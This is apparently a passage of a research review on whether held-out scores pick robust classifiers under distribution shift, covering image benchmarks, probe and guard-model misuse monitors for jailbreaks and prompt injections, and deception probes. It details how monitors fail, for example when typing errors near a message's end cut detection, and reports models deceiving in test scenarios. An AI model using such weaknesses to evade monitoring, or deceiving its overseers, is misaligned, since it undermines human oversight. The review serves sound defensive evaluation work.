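Teney and colleagues looked for the missing pattern, in which higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. They returned to Camelyon17 and took ten image networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds and between 1 and 10 passes over the data (epochs). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary classifiers. Each was a linear classifier on a frozen network's activations, much like a probe.

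They also trained classifiers with a method designed to produce variety. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together and minimises

classification loss + λ × similarity between copies

The similarity term compares the copies' gradients, which describe the activation changes that most affect each copy's output. Penalising similar gradients pushes the copies to rely on different features. The method produced 24,000 more classifiers.

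The ten original networks had similar accuracy on familiar data but different accuracy on shifted data, which is the vertical pattern again. Within a single network, more training tended to raise familiar accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, and in some cases this trend is visible only in enlarged plots. It is obvious in the plots of the varied classifiers, where shifted accuracy rises with familiar accuracy up to a peak and then falls.

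Teney and colleagues' linear analysis shows how this can happen without a shortcut reversing. The model predicts a quantity y from core features, which relate to y the same way everywhere, and from shortcuts, which equal y plus noise. Only the amount of noise differs between familiar and shifted data. If that amount changes enough, adding a shortcut increases error on shifted data.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let

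y = core + ε
shortcut = y + α × n

where ε and n are independent noise with variance 1, and α is 1 on familiar data. Someone who predicts y from the core feature alone has an average squared error of 1 on any data. The best prediction from both features on familiar data is halfway between them, and it reduces the error to 0.5. On other data, the error of that same prediction is (1 + α²)/4. If the noise in the shortcut doubles, so that α is 2, the error is 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the shortcut. The break-even point is α = √3, or about 1.73. The shortcut still points in the right direction throughout. The prediction fails because it trusts the shortcut as much as the familiar data justified.

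Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling lines because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Those studies relied on varying the architecture, but different architectures often learn similar solutions. Many also trained every model for a fixed time. To demonstrate the effect, Teney and colleagues replotted their own ordinary classifiers, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and showing all ten networks on one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the plot instead showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

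They make a similar criticism of studies that tune each method for accuracy on familiar data before testing it on shifted data. This tuning discards models that are less accurate on familiar data but more accurate on shifted data, so these studies can't show a trade-off.

### Would a developer train those models?

A falling line matters for selection only if it appears in pools that developers actually build. The variety method is weak evidence that it does, because Teney and colleagues chose its settings for producing a wide range of familiar accuracies, which no ordinary developer would set out to do. Adding low-scoring classifiers to a pool also doesn't change which one has the highest held-out score, so the deployed monitor would be the same. It can still increase selection regret if one of the added classifiers is more accurate on shifted data.

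The ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers are more realistic, since every developer has to decide how long to train. But their accuracies on familiar data differed so little that a developer with a few thousand held-out examples might not be able to rank them reliably. Choosing by held-out accuracy would then be closer to picking at random than to systematically favouring the fragile ones.

The paper's five other datasets provide better evidence. Teney and colleagues used only standard training methods on these, with ten seeds each, and recorded accuracy after every epoch. On four of the five, higher accuracy on familiar data was to some extent associated with lower accuracy on shifted data.

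Two datasets showed a clear trade-off between familiar and shifted performance. In Waterbirds, models sort birds into two types, and the dataset's creators deliberately reversed the link between bird and background in the test images. The trade-off appeared both in fine-tuned networks and in linear classifiers trained on frozen ones. The other dataset, WildTime-arXiv, has no engineered reversal. A small language model sorts the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, and the shifted abstracts come from a different period. The epoch with the best familiar score was not the one with the best shifted score, and the methods that did best on one kind of data tended to do worse on the other. Some of those methods rebalance the categories, so part of the difference between methods may reflect changes in how common each subject was, but that doesn't explain the trade-off between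 epochs of the same run.

The dataset nearest to safety monitoring is CivilComments, in which a classifier labels online comments as toxic or not. Mentions of groups such as Christians or LGBT people act as shortcuts in the training data. The target score was worst-group accuracy. For linear classifiers on a frozen language model, the trade-off was minimal, and the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data was also nearly the best on the target score. Fine-tuning the whole language model produced a larger trade-off, and the two scores usually peaked at different epochs. This suggests that choosing by held-out accuracy may be safer for probes than for guard models, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one very small language model.

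Held-out selection worked better on the remaining two datasets. In predicting whether hospital patients would soon be readmitted, models that scored higher on familiar data mostly scored higher on shifted data too. The same was true for classifying yearbook portraits from different periods, except for a small trade-off between the two scores among the most accurate models.

So among models that people would train, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Six datasets, one of them built to contain a reversal, can't show how often this happens, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate. Their results are most relevant to choosing when to stop training. McKenzie and colleagues made that choice using familiar data when they fine-tuned language models as monitors.

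### Can the benchmarks detect a harmful shortcut?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) identifies when a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. It shows that, under those conditions, familiar and shifted accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation. The paper also finds that most of the leading benchmarks do have this correlation. Those benchmarks are therefore poor tests of methods designed to remove shortcuts, because they don't penalise a model for using one.

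In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest that better tests would use data from before and after real events that changed the correlations, such as a pandemic.

This criticism doesn't refute the case for held-out selection, because a benchmark can be a poor test of shortcut removal and still be a fair sample of the shifts a classifier meets in use. If new cameras and later satellite images rarely make a shortcut harmful, then choosing by held-out accuracy works for those shifts. We also can't estimate how often this rule fails from only the benchmarks that test shortcut removal well, because that selection excludes the datasets on which the rule works. Whether the rule works for a monitor depends on whether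 its future traffic will resemble those excluded datasets or include people who deliberately avoid whatever the monitor has learned to look for.

The search for hidden subsets by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, shows that one dataset can contain both situations. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. An optimisation procedure then looked for a subset of a given size on which familiar and shifted accuracy had the lowest possible correlation. This table lists the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3:

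| Benchmark | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (photos from different collections) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
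| PACS (objects in different artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would work well for a hospital whose patients resembled the full set, but badly for one whose patients resembled the subset. Some patient characteristics differed between the two sets. For example, a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set.

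A search for reversals might find some by luck, so the researchers used one set of models to find each subset and another to measure the correlation. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the two sets came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong.

Wrong labels may still account for some of the effect. A more accurate model is more likely to predict a different label from the wrong one, which by itself produces a falling line. The check on the most misclassified examples rules this out only partly, because those examples probably include difficult cases as well as mislabelled ones. The effect is easiest to explain this way in small subsets, such as the 6% in PACS.

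The same study tested vision-language models, which classify images from a verbal description without training on the dataset. Their accuracy on the familiar data correlated positively with their accuracy on the hidden subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the benchmark. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have trained on neither set of images or, since the images were public, on both. Prompted monitors are similar in that they aren't trained on a developer's labelled examples, so there is less reason to expect a high score to come from shortcuts in those examples.

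### What predicts the pattern

Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the severity of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line. Larger shifts turn more features into shortcuts, which leads to vertical lines, unclear trends or falling lines. Under the most extreme shifts, nothing the models learned is useful and they all do badly. They call this ordering informal, but results from language tasks fit it. In one study they reviewed, familiar and shifted accuracy rose together on question answering, where the shifts were mild. The relation was inverse on three benchmarks that test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task are known to contain shortcuts, and the shifted test sets differ sharply from the training data.

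The severity of a shift doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* reports an experiment that added two kinds of random noise, of similar strength, to CIFAR-10 images. The R² between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was 0.44 when the noise affected every pixel independently, and 0.93 when pixels varied together as they do in the original images. A possible explanation from the paper's theory is that noise that follows the images' natural variation weakens every linear classifier's signal in the same proportion, while independent noise does the most damage to classifiers that rely on faint patterns, because it obscures those patterns first. A shift therefore changes the ranking when it affects something that some candidates use more than others.

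Reversing a shortcut, as in Waterbirds, is the most direct way to do that, but in the linear example above the shortcut only became noisier. In the satellite-image experiment from the previous section, the cause was wrong training labels. Sanyal and colleagues attribute that result to the combination of label errors and many nuisance features, which are inputs that are irrelevant to the label but that a model can use to memorise the errors.

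How well familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy depends as much on the breadth of the candidate pool, as the shortlist calculation showed, and on the type of choice as it does on the data. On Camelyon17, familiar accuracy gave little help in choosing between the ten pretrained networks, and when choosing how long to retrain a given network, higher familiar accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. A single correlation over all 1,000 classifiers would not have described either relationship. Developers who pick a layer, an architecture and a stopping point in turn would need to check separately whether familiar accuracy is a useful guide to each.

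Part of that check may be possible without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires only their outputs. It reports that when agreement on shifted data follows a straight line against agreement on familiar data, accuracy does too. A developer could therefore run the candidate monitors on unlabelled traffic and check whether their agreement follows such a line. For misuse monitors, however, almost all of that traffic is harmless, so agreement would mostly measure whether the candidates treat harmless requests alike, and could be high even if they disagreed about the few harmful ones.

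## Do held-out scores rank misuse monitors correctly on unfamiliar prompts?

Misuse monitors lose much of their accuracy on prompts from sources that were missing from their training data. It is harder to tell whether their ranking also changes, because most studies report scores on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts for only a handful of monitors, and the scores on familiar prompts are often nearly identical. In the most useful comparisons, which involve guard models, held-out scores within two or three points of each other don't reliably predict the order on other datasets, but the order mostly holds when the scores are far apart.

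### How far scores fall on new sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training) and attempts to extract a password. They also include prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, a tool's output or other text that a model reads while doing a task. The harmless prompts include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots.

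Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four open language models and tested them in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

| Language model probed | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on left-out datasets |
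|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

For the Llama probe, the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The problem didn't show up on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, where the same probe had an AUROC of 0.997.

The size of the drop varied between datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, the probe was 99.5% accurate when its training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% accurate when it didn't. On the Enron office emails, its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On SafeGuard, its accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

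Part of the drop in AUROC comes from how Fomin calculated it. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and the pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. The probes don't share a scale, since the best threshold was 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another. A deployed monitor is a single probe, so it avoids this problem. Accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell.

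In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs, all reading the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from above 99% on familiar data to between 77% and 82% on left-out datasets. Only seven of the datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts, which AUROC requires. On those seven, the five designs' average AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the simplest design on familiar data.

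The detection rate fell much further. With false positives held at 1%, the simplest probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts on familiar data and an average of 38.9% on the seven left-out datasets. It caught 93.5% on SafeGuard but 0.5% on AgentDojo, a collection of injections aimed at agents.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

In Fomin's data, a probe can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets (Fomin merged two of the original 18) contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Together, these 11 hold 61% of the prompts. A probe that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label it harmless without detecting anything about harm. Based on the paper's counts, a classifier that identified each prompt's dataset and guessed that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

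A prompt's dataset is easy to identify from its activations. A linear classifier trained on the same layer as the Llama probe matched 89.1% of prompts to the right dataset, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop. On five datasets with a more even mix of labels, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when Fomin left each one out of training. A mixed dataset can also have shortcuts, such as a phrase that its creators used only in the attacks.

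To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes each activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For Llama the dictionary had 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active at a time. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Fomin trained a probe on these features and defined the retention of feature *j* as

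r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets )

where w_j is the weight that the probe gives to the feature. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and no less than 1.8 whichever dataset is missing, its retention is 0.9. If the weight falls to 0.06 once a particular dataset is gone, its retention is 0.03. One real feature had a retention that low when Fomin removed a dataset of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions.

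Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in each probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Retention is also an imperfect test for shortcuts. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. When Fomin deleted the 14 Llama shortcuts, average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the drop.

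Standard methods for removing shortcuts didn't help much either. Fomin tried seven:

| Method | Change on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give all datasets equal total weight | −1.0 |
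| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last method had large effects that nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about whether it is malicious, so deleting the source information also damages what the monitor needs to detect malicious prompts.

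All of this evidence concerns a drop in performance. Probes have plenty of opportunity to rely on the source in Fomin's data, but the experiments don't measure whether candidates with higher held-out scores rely on it more.

### Do the probes change places?

Fomin's results on four language models allow a small direct comparison between rankings in cross-validation and on left-out datasets. The probe on Llama ranks last in cross-validation but second on left-out datasets. The probe on Gemma ranks first on both, so a developer choosing by cross-validation AUROC would have picked the right one. The four cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, while the scores on left-out datasets differ by up to 0.091.

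The choice looks worse if the developer keeps the default threshold of 0.5. Gemma's probe then labels 68.3% of left-out prompts correctly, and Llama's labels 81.8%. Gemma's probe ranks prompts slightly better than Llama's, but the scale of its scores doesn't suit that threshold. Recalibrating the threshold might fix this, but it would require examples of the new traffic.

Fomin reports each layer's accuracy only on left-out datasets, so we can't tell whether cross-validation would have found the best layer. Accuracy was 82.3% at layer 27, 81.8% at layer 31 and 71.6% at layer 19. Most of the gap between layer 19 and the other two comes from a single dataset, BIPIA, a large set of injections in emails, code and tables. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% at layer 31 and 7.4% at layer 19. Without it, all five layers tested would score between 82% and 86%.

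The best type of probe also depends on the data and the metric. On Llama's activations, a linear probe had a higher pooled AUROC than a small neural network (0.912 versus 0.841), but the network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and tied on two. The linear probe was also 7.3 points more accurate on Llama than a probe trained on sparse-autoencoder features, but 7.9 points less accurate on Gemma.

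David and colleagues examine five probe designs. The simplest is a linear probe that reads the last token of the user's message, and a second linear probe reads the average of the last 16 tokens. The other three process every token with a small neural network, then combine the results by averaging them, learning how much weight to give each token (attention), or selecting the highest values (MultiMax).

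| Probe design | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.796 | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | **0.845** | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Network, average | 0.747 | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Network, attention | 0.810 | **0.918** | 81.0% |
| Network, MultiMax | 0.839 | 0.879 | **82.1%** |

On the same left-out data, a different design scores best on each of the three metrics. The average AUROC per dataset is probably the fairest metric for comparing designs because it doesn't mix scores from separately trained probes, but it covers only seven datasets. The familiar data can't show which design is best, because every design is close to perfect there.

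Results on individual datasets show both a shared drop and a re-ranking. The table gives the share of prompts that each design labelled correctly with a threshold of 0.5:

| Left-out dataset | Linear, last token | Linear, last 16 | Average | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (malicious) | 78.0% | 89.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| InjecAgent (malicious) | 100.0% | 90.2% | 35.8% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
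| xLAM (harmless tool use) | 7.3% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT (harmless tool use) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

On APIGen-MT, all five designs flagged at least 97% of harmless prompts, so no selection rule could have found a good monitor in this pool. On xLAM, some designs flagged almost everything and others almost nothing. The designs' ranking on InjecAgent was nearly the reverse of their ranking on Mosscap.

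The simplest probe's perfect score on InjecAgent may be misleading. The same design flagged 93% of the harmless tool-use prompts in xLAM, so it may treat the format of a tool call as a sign of attack.

The ranking of guard models and probes also depends on the type of attack. Fomin compared the Llama probe, tested on left-out datasets, with Meta's LlamaGuard, setting the threshold so that both flagged 3% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard caught more of the direct harmful requests (97.4% against 63.9%), but the probe caught more of the injections hidden in emails and documents (60.4% against 27.4%). A developer who picked one of them by average score would be relying on an assumption about which attacks will be common.

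### Typing errors that AUROC hides

A shift can also be much milder than a new dataset. David and colleagues took the familiar test prompts and added ordinary typing errors, such as a neighbouring key in the last word, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop. They made an average of 3.3 character changes per message, mostly near its end. For the linear probe on the last token, the results were:

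| | Clean | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

At the strict threshold, the probe went from missing 2.6% of malicious prompts to missing 14.6%, while its AUROC fell by about half a point. AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% make up only one hundredth of the average. A monitor that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

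The changes in individual scores show how this happens. The median malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but one in 20 fell by 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A malicious prompt whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.45 would still outscore almost every harmless prompt, so AUROC would barely change, but the prompt might now be below the threshold. The errors also raised the scores of some harmless prompts. To keep false positives at 1%, a developer would have to raise the threshold and would miss even more attacks.

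The damage from a typing error depends on where a probe reads. An error rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect shrank to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the end of the message is therefore vulnerable to errors there. A small neural network reading the same final token lost 12.5 points of detection, about as much as the linear probe.

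David and colleagues also ran a harsher test, with a typing error in every second word. The table shows the change in detection at 1% false positives:

| Probe design | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Network, average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Network, attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Network, MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

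Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few bad tokens at the end, but not errors spread throughout it. Attention and MultiMax can instead use the tokens that remain clear.

These figures are changes in detection rates, not the rates themselves, but they are large enough to show that the ranking changes. With errors in every second word, the averaging network caught at most 83.2% of attacks, even if it caught all of them on clean text, while the linear probe caught about 90.6%. With errors near the end, the linear probe caught 85.4%. The averaging network did better unless it caught less than 85.7% on clean text, which is unlikely for a probe with near-perfect accuracy. The two kinds of typing errors therefore rank these designs in opposite orders, so no single score on clean text could predict both rankings.

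In another comparison from the same study, held-out detection would have led to the right choice. David and colleagues made two improved versions of the linear probe. They trained one on prompts with typing errors. For the other, they appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message and read the activation at the end of that text, far from any errors in the message.

| Version of the linear probe | Detection on clean text | Detection with typing errors |
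|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained with typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after an added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The order is the same in both columns. The version with the added text also did better on left-out datasets, where it caught an average of 47.2% of attacks at 1% false positives, compared with 38.9% for the original. A developer choosing by detection on clean text would have picked the best of the three. The other two differ by 0.1 points on clean text, which is too little to rely on, but by 8.4 points under typing errors.

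### Guard models on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on public test prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. This is closer to the choice many companies face, because they can download a guard model and choose one by its published scores. The table covers the nine models for which Young reports both results, and its column of errors on harmless prompts covers the whole test.

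| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 10.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
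| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first of the nine guard models on public prompts but fifth on the new ones. Across all nine, the Spearman rank correlation between the two orderings is about 0.10, where 1 means they match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a guard model's score on public prompts is almost useless for predicting its rank on new ones.

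The test doesn't support that conclusion, because 135 of the 145 new prompts call for a refusal. A program that refused everything would score 93%, far above every model in the table. The two models with the highest scores on new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, wrongly refuse about a third of harmless prompts, but such errors barely lower a model's score on the new test.

The change in the mix of prompts explains some of the re-ranking. If each model had kept its whole-test error rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and only the share of harmful prompts had risen to 93%, LlamaGuard-3-1B would have moved from sixth place to fourth and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B from eighth to fifth. LlamaGuard-3-8B would have scored 27%, close to its actual 24.8%, so its fall from 51.1% mostly reflects the shortage of harmless prompts, which it nearly always classifies correctly. Qwen3Guard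 would have scored 83% instead of 33.8%, so the change in mix does not explain its drop.

Without the two models that refuse too much, the rank correlation rises to 0.68. The three best models on public prompts are then also the three best on new ones, but in reverse order. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B beats Qwen3Guard by 13 points. With 145 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also makes slightly more errors on harmless prompts, which could explain a small part of its lead.

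Public scores thus separated good guard models from poor ones, but they didn't identify the best of the good ones. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little they lose on new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. But it would be a poor choice for most purposes, because it refused too often and sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them. Young found such answers in 11.1% of its responses.

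Young suggests that some models may have trained on the public prompts, which would inflate their scores, but notes that the experiment can't prove this. If they did, the public score isn't a true held-out score, and the comparison is more a test of published benchmarks than of a developer's own validation set. The numbers also call for some caution, since the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts while the stated total is 1,445, and one passage puts Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's rate of wrongful refusal at 25.7%.

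### Guard models with the same training data

A fairer test compares guard models that learned from the same dataset. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) includes such results in its evaluation of a new guard model it introduces. The evaluation uses three public datasets of labelled prompts: AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The metric is F1, which combines precision and the detection rate and is high only if both are high.

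The rank correlations below follow from their results. The last column is the selection regret of choosing by held-out F1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | Range of held-out F1 | Rank correlation | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 6 | 85.7–88.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 points |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 4 | 86.6–88.0 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 7 | 86.9–89.1 | −0.29 | 2.0 |
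| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 4 | 86.9–89.1 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 4 | 68.7–83.7 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 4 | 68.7–83.7 | 1.00 | 0 |

Among the models trained on ToxicChat, held-out scores differed by up to 15 points, and the model with the highest held-out score also scored highest on both other datasets. Held-out scores differed by at most 2.3 points among models trained on the other two datasets, and their correlation with scores on unfamiliar datasets ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive. The shortlist calculation for image classifiers would predict this pattern.

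The model with the best held-out score beat the average of its pool on the new data in five of the six comparisons. In the exception, where models were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, it was half a point below average. It was never more than 2 points behind the best model in its pool, partly because the candidates often performed similarly on the new data also.

The pools are small, and the six comparisons aren't independent, since the same models appear in several of them. Islam and colleagues also took many of the scores from earlier papers. Each dataset's creators tried to cover a broad range of unsafe prompts, so moving from one dataset to another is probably a milder shift than facing attackers who adapt.

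### A probe that transferred well

Probes that detect high-stakes conversations performed well on unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues trained them on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, requests to agents with tools, and attempts in several languages to elicit harmful replies. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, and similar probes reached 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on word counts from the same examples did far worse, so the probes had learned more than word frequencies.

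The training data may explain much of the difference from Fomin's results. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and was told to make the two as similar as possible in other respects. Language, tone and length were therefore poor predictors of the label. In Fomin's data, the source alone was enough to predict the label of most prompts. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same probe on both kinds of data.

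The test was also easier in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, which kept the definition of "high-stakes" the same, and the researchers removed ambiguous examples from both. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

A good average shows that held-out selection picked a layer that worked, but not that it picked the best one. Layer 31 scored best in cross-validation with an early version of the probe, but layer 30 came out slightly ahead when the researchers repeated it. Accuracy on familiar data rose up to that point and then declined slowly, so neighbouring layers were nearly tied. The researchers don't report how other layers of the same model performed on the outside datasets, so the selection regret for this choice is unknown.

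They chose the attention design because it had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95, on development examples from four of the six outside datasets. On the final test data, the softmax design, which gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens, did only slightly better.

The two datasets without development examples gave opposite results. On the multilingual one, the probes did better than every language-model monitor except those based on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, which contains posts about mental health, the probes did worse than almost all the language-model monitors, and the researchers don't know why.

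Fine-tuned language models were more erratic, with results on the outside datasets varying substantially between random seeds. For Gemma-3-12B, changing the number of training examples per update raised its AUROC on the tool-use dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9. The researchers noticed this because they had development data that differed from the training data. They don't report whether validation loss on the synthetic data would have favoured the better setting.

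## Do held-out scores rank deception probes correctly on new kinds of deception?

The probe with the best held-out score sometimes performs best on new kinds of deception and sometimes worst, but each direct comparison covers only two to five candidates. Often several probes separate the held-out examples perfectly, so they tie for the best score. Labels for deception are also less reliable than labels for misuse, which makes a change in ranking harder to interpret.

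### Why deception is hard to label

A reader can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with a crime, but has to know what a speaker believed to tell whether a false statement is a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that there are no real examples of the most worrying case, a highly capable model with goals its developers didn't intend.

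Researchers therefore usually tell a model to lie or put it in a fictional scenario that gives it a reason to lie. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret-service agent whose facility had suffered a breach. When the President asked whether the documents were safe, the model said they were. It also described its character's stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

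A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, and its false answers about its identity may have been sincere. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to lie that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training 13 models with hidden behaviours and keeping only the replies whose written reasoning revealed the true belief. For example, one model believed a user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. This check is a kind of lie detection, so it leaves out any lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

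Wrong labels affect the ranking of monitors as well as their scores. If a test set labels harmless role-play as deception, the top-ranked monitor may be the one that is best at detecting role-play.

### The standard probe and its layer

Much of this research builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. Each training example is an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a true fact cut off five words before its end. The same facts follow both instructions, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations on the words of the fact.

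They tested it on situations where a model has an opportunity to deceive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reused four of these datasets, with labels from GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Situation | Honest | Deceptive | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | A character with a reason to lie answers a question | 59 | 172 | 140 |
| Insider Trading Report | A trader reports on a trade that used inside information | 194 | 61 | 218 |
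| Insider Trading Confirm | After hiding the tip, the trader answers a direct question about it | 38 | 84 | 29 |
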